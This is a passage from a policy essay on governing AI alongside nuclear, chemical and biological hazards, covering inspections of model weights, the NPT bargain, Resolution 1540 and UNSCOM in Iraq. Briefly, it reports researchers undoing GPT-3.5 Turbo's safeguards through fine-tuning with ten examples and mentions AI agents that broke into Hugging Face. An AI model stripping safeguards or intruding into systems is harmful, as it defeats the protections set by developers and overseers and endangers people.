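If a Chinese inspector asked to examine an American company's model weights, the United States might object, and existing treaties already allow for this kind of objection. Under its model safeguards agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector, although repeated refusals can go to its Board. A party to the CWC can also reject proposed inspectors. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from joining a challenge inspection. Under the annex's general rules, a state also cannot remove anyone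 from the team after it has received notice of an inspection.

These rules would keep the Chinese inspector out, but a Swiss inspector could copy the weights just as easily. Member states would also remember that governments used the Iraq inspections of the 1990s to gather intelligence. If China accused an American company, the challenge rule would exclude both Chinese and American inspectors. Nearly all the companies that train frontier models are in those two countries, so the inspectorate might struggle to find enough other people who understood what they were looking at.

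The third request comes after the AI division finds that a model gives good advice on making a virus spread more easily. Biologists elsewhere ask for the details so that they can repeat the test. Publishing everything would show attackers which model to use and what to ask it, but if the division published nothing, governments would have to restrict a product on evidence they could not check.

Computer-security researchers often handle a similar problem by telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing later, typically after 90 days. This could work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer could fix it before the details were published. With an open-weight model, no fix would reach every copy, so a delay would achieve much less. In that case, the institution should let a second qualified team repeat the test in private and publish only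 the conclusion, although other scientists would still have to trust the two teams.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

The IAEA's safeguards model forbids the agency from sharing what it learns with "any State, organization or person", except its Board and the staff who need the information for safeguards work. A state can also ask inspectors to read sensitive designs on its own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. The model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA (2026) still uses, requires rules for handling confidential information, staff contracts and responding to breaches. In the United States, the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, has to balance a company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

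Reading on the premises would suit model weights, which could stay on the developer's computers during a test. Merging the agencies would not be enough to give AI specialists access to safeguards information. The ban on telling other organisations would not apply between divisions of the same institution, but the same clause limits the information to staff with safeguards duties, which AI specialists would not have. The clause appears in well over a hundred agreements, and the agency would need each state's consent to change that state's agreement.

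Managed access, which the chemical companies helped to work out, also applies to challenge inspections. The host can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, but it must still allow as much access as it can. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, agreements for individual sites can settle in advance which areas inspectors enter and how the site stores confidential information. The United States made similar arrangements for IAEA visits, and the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* mentions measures to protect national-security information.

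The host at a chemical plant can cover a control panel and still let inspectors take a sample from a pipe, but at an AI company the covered computer may be what the inspectors came to examine. They would need an equivalent of the limited chemical test, which gives an answer without revealing anything else. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed such a device for nuclear warheads. It measures radiation from a closed container and shows only pass or fail, so an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons can use it without learning about the warhead's design.

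A similar procedure for AI might work like this:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the weights it has in use. A standard program can reduce 2 terabytes to 32 bytes, and changing a single weight would almost certainly change the result.
2. Inspectors check that the file under test has the same fingerprint.
3. The developer's computer runs the inspectors' questions.
4. The inspectors learn only whether the score passed an agreed limit.

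No inspector would need to handle the weights, but both sides would have to trust the computer that does these steps, and the developer would see the questions unless the computer hid them too. The inspectors would also need a way to confirm that customers were using the same file.

The CWC's rules on leaving a site would also need to change. During a challenge inspection, the team may inspect vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This is enough to catch someone removing drums of chemicals, but not portable drives.

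### Testing at home and sharing the results

Governments could avoid many of these problems by testing their own companies' models and sharing only the results. One precedent is the OPCW's network of designated laboratories, which analyse samples away from the inspected site. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay in the network, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the UN.

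National AI institutes could take similar tests. An international unit might send each institute ten harmless models, some with hidden abilities, and check whether the institute sorted them correctly. Even if an institute got all ten right, the unit could be 95% confident only that the institute is right more than about 74% of the time, so the unit would have to repeat the test with new models.

The larger difficulty is that even a competent institute might protect its own country's companies. The OPCW can deal with this by sending parts of a sample to laboratories in different countries. An AI inspectorate could not do the same without sending the weights abroad. It could let foreign experts watch the test, which would bring back the problem of managed access, or ask another country's institute to test the model over the internet without seeing its weights. The second option is much easier,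 but some abilities show up only when testers can alter the model.

### Whether compartments defeat the purpose

An institution can also divide up its secrets and give each staff member only those they need for their work. Suppose each person with access to a secret has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 20 people know it, the chance of a leak is about 2% a year. If 500 people know it, roughly the whole staff of the OPCW, the chance is about 39%.

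| Remedy | The biologist and the nuclear test | The rival's inspector and the weights | The dangerous biological result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA confidentiality rules | Do not give her access | Keep the weights on site, but cannot undo a leak | Protect the result, but outsiders cannot check it |
| Managed access | Could give her a cleared score | Could work if both sides trust the computer | Could let a second team repeat the test |
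| Compartments | Keep her out of the secret part | Limit who can leak, not what a leaker can take | Allow a few experts to check it |
| Tests by each state | Give her the result only | Settle it if the rival trusts the other state's institute | Allow a check if two institutes can test the model |

One objection to compartments is that they remove the benefit of a shared institution. If biologists cannot read the AI division's files, working for the same institution hardly helps them. This objection seems right for nuclear weapon design. The secret data would stay with a few people from nuclear-armed states, and everyone else would get much the same cleared summary that a separate agency could send them.

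This argument is less convincing for AI and biology, because much of the information worth sharing is not the most secret. A DNA supplier needs to know which altered sequences its software misses, but not the weights of the model that designed them. Hugging Face could have used the name of a server and the time of an alert in July without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models. A small group cleared for both subjects could read the sensitive files and write a warning that others can use.

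Such a group could also work between separate bodies, as the NNSA's specialists did when they wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Compartments therefore preserve most of the benefit of cooperation, but they leave much less to gain from a merger. One institution would still be easier to administer, because it could have a single set of clearances and penalties, while four separate bodies would need up to six agreements to share secrets in pairs. The four bodies could get most of that advantage by signing one common agreement.

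A group cleared for every division's files would need access to nuclear weapons data, so nearly all of its members would probably come from nuclear-armed states. They would write the warnings, and the institution's other member states would have to act on them without seeing the evidence.

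## Whether the nuclear treaty's unequal bargain would carry over to AI

A state that has to act on warnings it cannot check will probably want something in return. Under the NPT, the best-known deal of this kind, most parties accepted stricter rules than the five recognised nuclear powers did, in exchange for promises about technology and disarmament. Under an AI version, countries without frontier developers would accept limits in return for access to models, computing power or safety testing.

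### What the parties promised in 1968

The NPT divides states by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed outside. The text on UNODA's website contains four promises that make up the bargain:

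| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them, or seek help in making them |
| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | All parties | To facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses |
| VI | All parties, though only some have weapons to give up | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |

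Inspectors can check whether a state keeps the first two promises, and Article III sets deadlines for agreeing on safeguards with the IAEA. Article VI requires only that states negotiate on disarmament, and it sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also conclude these negotiations, but it did not say when.

Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. The main suppliers weakened the incentive this created in 2008, when they exempted India from their own stricter rules. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons partly for the sake of trade could see that India had kept its weapons and got much of the trade anyway.

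Article V of the nuclear treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, without charging them for the research. No country ever received such an explosion, because the idea proved impractical. A treaty that promised access to a particular kind of AI model could become outdated much faster.

States that consider the bargain unfair have few ways to change it. An amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty originally required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the other states some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. They can still leave on three months' notice. Only North Korea has tried, announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

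### The disarmament promise and the 2026 conference

Many governments without nuclear weapons complain that they kept their promises while the five did not. The five can answer that the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths, from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

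More recent developments support the complaint. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Alexis Cudey writes in BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces and that China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also expanding theirs.

The parties review the treaty every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, produced four drafts and said he had aimed "to make everyone equally unhappy". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the early text criticised the modernisation of arsenals, called for a successor to New START and noted that extending the treaty forever did not entitle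 anyone to keep nuclear weapons forever. The fourth draft weakened or removed all of this, along with a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which was one of the few passages on AI's dangers.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the conflict over Iran as the main reason even this weaker text failed. The United States insisted on criticism of Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Iran refused to accept this and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The same article notes that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia objected in 2022 to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had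 occupied.

Cudey argues that all three failures occurred because governments have come to treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate obligations. As a result, he argues, the weapon states demand restraint from others while their own disarmament stalls. This may explain why there is so little goodwill at the conferences, but it does not explain the final breakdowns, none of which was mainly about Article VI. Because everyone must agree, one regional conflict can also block the whole document. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

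Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers it was wrong to assume that other states would keep their obligations if the powers neglected theirs. So far nearly all the other states have kept them. An unequal bargain can evidently survive decades of resentment, although many of these states may have complied because they never wanted nuclear weapons or could rely on an ally's.

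### Vaguer promises about biology and chemistry

Article X of the BWC uses much the same language as the NPT about the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. According to *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025), Soviet-bloc states first proposed the provision in 1971. The provision gave countries that had never considered making biological weapons a reason to join.

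Article X does not specify how much help is enough, so each party judges its own performance. In 2011 the parties encouraged one another to report every two years on what they had done. By 2024 only 12 of them had ever reported, along with the European Union and a partnership of donor countries. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say that American sanctions and embargoes violate the article by keeping out medical and biological supplies. The accused governments reply that they provide a great deal of help and do not restrict legitimate trade, and there is no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

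A compromise before the treaty's working group would create a 20-member steering group and a voluntary fund to organise this help. The steering group would not judge whether a party had done enough or rule on refused exports, powers that some developing countries had wanted it to have. Shearer and colleagues report that the plan seemed to have broad support in December 2024 but did not reach consensus.

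Article XI of the CWC makes a similar promise about chemistry. It also forbids parties from restricting trade with each other in ways that are incompatible with the treaty, and governments have argued ever since over whether export controls do so. But the CWC is fairer than the NPT because it bans chemical weapons for every party. The United States, the last party with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023. Resentment over export controls is easier to contain when the countries that impose them have also given up the weapons.

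### The unfinished trade in pathogens and vaccines

WHO members are trying to negotiate a more exact bargain. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic data and would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute. Richer countries want scientists to be able to use the data freely, because Chinese scientists' early release of the COVID virus's genome helped others develop vaccines quickly. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought several times as many doses as they needed. Some therefore want to keep the data in a closed database whose users must first sign a contract with the WHO. Richer countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency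 would go to the WHO, but they do not want scientists to have to sign contracts before using the data.

James Love, who runs a non-profit that works on access to knowledge, suggests attaching the conditions to products instead. Anyone could use the data, but a company would have to sign a fair-access contract before selling its vaccine in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, replies that by then those countries would have lost their bargaining power and the company could refuse. Her objection would be weaker if many countries with large markets imposed the condition together, since a company could not easily give up sales in all of them.

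After their November session, WHO member states again promised to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They reported significant progress and plan three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

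The 20% figure is the most useful part of this bargain for an AI treaty to copy. Observers could check whether an AI company had set aside a stated share of its computing power for poorer countries, but they could dispute indefinitely whether it had provided the fullest possible exchange.

### The case for an AI version

OpenAI's leaders suggested an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In that paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI, rather than a single one. Either arrangement could include conditional access, in which a country gets AI technology or help with it only while it follows agreed rules.

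Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a form of this for civilian AI. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI developers met its standards. Other members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. These restrictions resemble the NPT's rule on nuclear supplies, and should work best for chips because only a few countries can make them.

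Such a bargain would give countries a reason to join even if they saw little danger from AI. The NPT has 191 parties. Nobody can say how many more of them would have nuclear weapons without the treaty, but its promises of peaceful nuclear technology made it easier for governments to defend at home a decision not to build weapons.

Countries without frontier developers could also contribute by stopping chip smuggling, regulating their own data centres and DNA suppliers, and refusing to host developers trying to escape another country's rules. If even a few of these countries did not join, such developers could move there.

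The UN is already trying to raise money to widen access to AI. In 2024 member states asked Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He responded in July 2025 with a report on giving every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). His options included philanthropic money, credits for computing time, shared regional centres and fellowships. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for a global fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

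If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among 150 countries, each would get $20 million. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and equipment, that would buy 400 chips, enough to run about 13 copies of a very large open model. Even if one country got all the money, it could buy only 60,000 chips, fewer than half the number needed for the 100-day frontier training run described earlier. The fund could therefore help countries use and adapt AI, but it could not make them equals of the United States or China.

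In their request, the member states also did not ask recipients to accept any limits in return. The proposed fund is aid, and donors would have to add conditions to make it one side of a bargain. Some countries that welcome the aid would probably object to those conditions.

### Three differences from the nuclear bargain

In 1968 the governments that promised to share nuclear technology largely controlled it, but the American government does not own OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It can more easily forbid a company to export a product than force the company to provide one cheaply abroad for decades. It could buy access and give it away, as it does with food aid, but then the promise would depend on each year's budget.

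AI's benefits are also commercial and available immediately. A government that wants a nuclear reactor needs years of help from a supplier, while its civil servants can subscribe to an AI model today without signing a treaty. To make that access a reward, AI suppliers would have to agree to withhold it from countries that refused the rules. The suppliers would lose sales, and countries might see the offer as a threat. Article IV of the NPT calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right", on the condition that countries keep the treaty's other promises. It would be hard to persuade them to accept a weaker right to AI, which they already use.

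An offer would be more attractive if it included things that are hard to buy, such as a role for a country's experts in pre-release safety tests, or early warning of software flaws that a new model can exploit.

The third difference is that no date divides states that have frontier AI from those that don't. A nuclear explosion is a clear event that other countries can detect. AI improves by degrees, and a developer can reach the frontier within a few years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released an open-weight model that it said rivalled leading closed ones. If negotiators chose a cut-off date, developers would race to qualify before it. A threshold based on computing power would keep going out of date as algorithms improved.

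The NPT mostly restricted states without nuclear weapons, because it was meant to stop more of them from building bombs. For now, much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the companies that already have it. A treaty that limited only countries without frontier AI would leave these companies free to train more dangerous models, so the United States and China would have to make the main concession. Article VI of the NPT commits the nuclear states to pursue disarmament but sets no deadline. An AI version would need measurable limits on the leading developers from the first day, such as tests they must pass before training a larger model.

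### Open models and dependence

Conditional access can also make a country dependent on whoever sets the conditions. Gomes makes this argument about restricting open-weight models. Together, the United States and China have 49 cloud regions with chips suited to AI, and the rest of the world has 52. If developers stopped publishing weights, most governments would have to send their data to foreign companies' computers to use a good model.

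Cheaper AI would not remove this dependence. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but a country that can use foreign models cheaply still cannot train its own or adapt closed ones freely. Rost judges AI governance partly by non-domination, a term from political philosophy meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A hospital system that a foreign company could switch off during a trade dispute would fail this test.

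Those concerned about security reply that attackers can strip an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Gomes accepts that these risks can't be separated from the benefits to poorer countries. He also points out that closed models' safeguards can be removed. In one experiment, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can still close the account of a customer who does this.

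How much a country depends on its supplier, and how much control the supplier keeps, vary with the form of access:

| What the country gets | Can the supplier take it back? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a closed model over the internet | At once | The country depends on the supplier |
| Credits for foreign computing time | At once, or when they run out | The same, though the country can choose its own model |
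| Chips for its own data centre | No, but it can withhold replacements | The country might use them for banned work |
| Model weights | No | Thieves and attackers can copy them |
| A place in safety tests | Yes, but not the knowledge gained | The supplier may hide the most useful details |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear fuel, which a reactor uses up over several years. If a supplier stops deliveries, the country loses access gradually and has time to answer an accusation or find another supplier. Chips for running tested models would therefore be a better basis for a bargain than frontier weights. A treaty could also require long notice before anyone cuts off a remote model, except in an emergency. The security argument against sharing weights is much weaker for models that pass tests for dangerous abilities, and developers could publish those weights.

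### One negotiation across three hazards

Supporters of a joint institution could argue that it would make these bargains easier, because countries could trade a concession on one hazard for a concession on another. The United States and Indonesia, for example, could negotiate over AI, disease and nuclear weapons in one institution. In an earlier dispute of this kind, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines it could not afford.

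The invented figures below show how much each concession would be worth to each country, with losses as negative numbers.

| Concession | Indonesia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States provides AI chips and a place in safety tests | +5 | −2 |
| Indonesia shares samples of new pathogens immediately | −3 | +6 |
| The United States makes verified cuts to its nuclear arsenal | +4 | −10 |

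In separate talks, each country would refuse a concession that brought it only a loss. If they combined the first two, Indonesia would gain 2 and the United States 4, so both should accept. This is the best argument for negotiating over the hazards together, and the approach has worked in trade. In the talks that created the World Trade Organization, many developing countries accepted stricter patent rules as part of a package that also promised them better access for textiles and farm goods, though some later regretted it.

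If the countries added the nuclear cuts, Indonesia would gain 6, but the United States would lose 6 and refuse the package. Indonesia could drop its demand for the cuts, but in a large institution, over a hundred other states with the same grievance might not, and any of them could block the deal if it needed consensus. The United States might also offer chips in the hope that Indonesia would stop asking about disarmament, which would give other countries a reason to distrust AI aid.

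The 2026 nuclear conference shows how hard it is to get one part of a package adopted on its own. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China opposed it, with China objecting to a "selective approach", and it failed.

A single deal covering several hazards would also make cooperation on each one more vulnerable to disputes over the others. If an American company withdrew its model from Indonesia, the Indonesian government might stop sharing virus samples, and every country would be slower to detect an outbreak. Indonesia would have less reason to retaliate like this if the health agreement were separate.

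Governments do not need a common institution to make such trades, because the same foreign ministries negotiate on all these subjects. The United States left the WHO and takes no part in the pathogen talks, but it is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these deals are "like termites" in the house that the WHO's members are trying to build. The United States and Indonesia could do something similar with AI by signing two separate agreements that take effect only together. They could leave nuclear weapons out, but Indonesia would have to bargain alone with a much stronger country.

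## Precedents that cover several kinds of weapon

Governments have sometimes put several hazards under one arrangement without trading concessions on each. Security Council Resolution 1540 sets legal duties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Two UN inspectorates searched Iraq for more than one kind of weapon, and the WHO's International Health Regulations cover chemical and radiation emergencies as well as disease. In each case, governments had to decide what to combine and what to leave with existing bodies.

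### How Resolution 1540 bound every state

In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* names his network as one reason for the resolution, along with the fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The weapons treaties had different members and rules, and they dealt mainly with governments, while private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying the goods and knowledge.

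The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to give binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace. Unlike a treaty, the resolution bound every UN member at once, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that this was much quicker than making a treaty. It adds that the resolution does not authorise force, so its success would depend on whether a committee and willing states could get others to carry it out.

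Under the text of the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), every state must:

1. give no support to non-state actors who try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them
2. pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, own, move or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tries
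3. control "related materials", which means accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and licensing exports, with penalties for offenders

A footnote defines three terms. Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry the weapons. A non-state actor is a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons and are already covered by a relevant international agreement or national control list. The Council did not define the weapons themselves. Treaties already defined chemical and biological weapons, and the meaning of "nuclear weapon" was clear without a definition.

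The Council combined the legal duties and reporting for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but left inspection unchanged. Under paragraph 5, the resolution does not alter states' obligations under the NPT, the BWC or the CWC, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

### A committee that any member can stop

All 15 Security Council members sit on the committee that monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540. The Council set up the committee in 2004 for no more than two years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently until November 2032, according to the UN 1540 Committee. Up to nine experts support the committee and can advise states that ask for help, but the Stimson Center notes that they have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. They are also not allowed to tell a state which of its many duties to deal with first.

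The experts need the committee's permission for their own proposals, and a single objection blocks a proposal. If each of the 15 members independently objected to one proposal in 20, fewer than half of proposals would get through (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United States complained in 2022 that no other Council body had to work this way. Russia wants to keep the experts under strict control.

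This rule caused trouble in 2025, when the committee went through six drafts of its yearly programme of work and adopted none. At a Council debate that August, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping experts away from conferences, including a forum on carrying out the BWC. He also accused China of blocking the programme with false claims about export controls, which China denied, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

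The committee adopted its 2026 programme after a single draft. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) that her team knew the other members' positions well and had avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. This approach got the committee working again, but it also suggests that adding AI would be hard. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

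The experts' careers offer some support for a joint body. Luiz Carlos de Faria, who became their coordinator in January 2026, has worked as a nuclear safeguards inspector at the IAEA and managed a branch of the OPCW's inspectorate. People with his background are evidently useful to a body that covers several weapons, though he gained that experience at two separate organizations.

### What two decades of reports show

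The resolution called on every state to report within six months on what it had done. By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report. That is a high share for the UN, but a report shows only what a government says it has done. The committee's experts enter each country's measures in a standard table, called a matrix, which is better at showing whether a law exists than whether anyone enforces it.

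Results look worse on more demanding measures. Only 48 states had submitted a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as a point of contact. But when researchers surveyed such officials in 2020, they reached 105 and got 34 replies, and many were unsure what their role was. UNODA reports that 6 of the 11 members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have passed export-control laws. The other five apparently have not, even though the Council made such controls compulsory 22 years ago.

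Some governments are held back mainly by a lack of money and lawyers, rather than a lack of goodwill. The resolution invites richer states to help, and the committee's chair reported in August 2025 that 24 states had made 33 requests since March 2024. The committee can take a long time to produce even basic guidance. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider writing a technical guide to the resolution, and the first one, on export controls, appeared only in late 2025.

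The committee carried out full reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and must finish the next by December 2027. At the August 2025 debate, South Korea asked whether the matrix, last revised in 2017, still suits current technology. The 2027 review would be an obvious time to answer that question.

Resolution 1540 got nearly every government to report on three kinds of weapon, and probably led many to pass laws they would otherwise have put off. The number of attacks or illegal sales those laws prevented is much harder to estimate.

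### Whether the Council was making law

The Security Council usually deals with a particular conflict or country, but in 2004 it ordered all states to pass permanent laws on a general subject, as it had done on terrorist financing in 2001. India asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" and objected that the Council was giving itself new powers to legislate for the whole world.

The objection is partly that states normally choose which treaties to join, but only 15 of them voted on Resolution 1540. Any of the five permanent members, all of which had nuclear weapons, could have vetoed it. The Acronym Institute records that other governments also asked why the text did not mention disarmament, and whether it would make some states' weapons look legitimate.

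Defenders could answer that a rule some states could decline would not work, because terrorists would look for the country with the weakest laws. They could add that the vote was unanimous and that the negotiators changed the text to meet many of the complaints. Pakistan, then on the Council, voted in favour.

The dispute has softened in practice. In February 2026 India itself ran a course on the resolution with the UN's disarmament office, for officials from nine Asian and African countries. But Russia told the Council in August 2025 that any "control and oversight" by the committee would be unacceptable. States seem willing to tolerate laws made this way as long as nobody checks compliance too closely.

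### What a "1540 for AI" would oblige states to do

The Council could in principle declare that dangerous AI threatens international peace and order all states to control it. If it followed the 2004 text closely, the result might look like this:

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not support non-state actors who seek the weapons | Do not support anyone who seeks to cause mass harm with AI | Few, if the government knows of the plan |
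| Forbid non-state actors to make or own the weapons | Forbid anyone to train or own a dangerous model without a licence | No agreed definition of a dangerous model; the makers are lawful companies |
| Account for and guard related materials | Register large groups of chips and guard model weights | Officials can count chips but not secret copies of weights |
| Control borders and exports | License exports of chips, weights and remote access | Weights cross borders as data, and anyone can download open ones |
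| Report to a committee | Report laws, licences and serious incidents | Rival states would read one another's reports |

The second row is the hardest to adapt to AI. No company has a legitimate reason to own a nerve-gas shell, so a government can ban private ownership. But private companies legally train nearly all the most capable AI models. The resolution would outlaw their main business if "non-state actor" included them, and would not cover the most important developers if it excluded companies that obey their own country's law. An AI version would therefore have to require a licensing system, and the Council would have to say what a developer must do to get a licence.

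Resolution 1540 also depends on lawful companies, but mostly as gatekeepers. In March 2026 its experts met the delivery company DHL, which checks shipments and customers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Chip sellers and cloud-computing companies could check their customers in a similar way. This part of the resolution would be fairly easy to apply to AI, and it wouldn't require the Council to decide how capable a model is allowed to be.

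The definition of related materials would be harder to copy for AI because it relies on lists that governments have spent decades agreeing on, covering nuclear equipment, toxic chemicals and pathogens. There is no comparable international list of AI models, and national ones are unstable. In January 2025 the United States introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced in May that it would drop the rule.

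Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the Council should widen Resolution 1540 to cover AI explicitly. One of Punzi's reasons is that the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is mistaken, because the resolution's definition of related materials includes anything on a relevant list that "could be used" for the weapons it covers. For example, states must control a fermenter, which is dual-use, if it is on such a list.

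Punzi's other point about definitions is sounder. An AI-guided drone specially designed to carry a biological weapon would count as a means of delivery, but a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus would not. Punzi also suggests that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction, partly because it can spread political disinformation. With a definition that broad, states would probably never agree on what they had to ban.

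The Council may not need a new resolution to cover the use of AI to make biological weapons. The second duty already covers it, because that duty applies to every method of making them. If governments added certain biological design tools to their export-control lists, the third duty would cover those tools too. Neither duty would cover an AI system that causes harm without a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

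The committee would also need people who understand AI, and it has had trouble filling nine posts for three older kinds of weapon. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), by researchers at the UN's university, warns that a few private companies, mostly American, have most of the safety expertise and computing power, which limits what the UN can regulate.

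A resolution also has to avoid a veto by any of the Council's five permanent members. When the Council discussed AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Russia has objected to bringing digital development and information security into the 1540 committee's work. A narrower resolution on terrorists' use of AI might have a better chance, but even that subject is sensitive. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members had tense talks in September 2026 over how a planned statement on terrorism should refer to new technology.

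For now, most of the AI work connected to Resolution 1540 is research and training. Since September 2025, British universities have been studying new technologies with the UN in a project described in UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched*. The UN office that supports the committee is also looking for donors for an AI tool that would help customs officials recognise controlled goods. Neither project requires the Council to regulate AI developers.

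### One inspectorate for several weapons in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had far more power than the 1540 committee. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 km. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA.

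The Council divided the work according to which bodies already existed. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, though it had missed a large secret programme. There was no chemical inspectorate until the OPCW opened in 1997, and there has never been a biological one. UNSCOM still helped with the nuclear work. It could name undeclared sites for the IAEA to visit, and it supplied helicopters and pictures from an American U-2 spy plane.

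UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its biological inspectors had a harder time because Iraq denied having made any biological weapons. They found the best early evidence in trade records. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of the imported medium.

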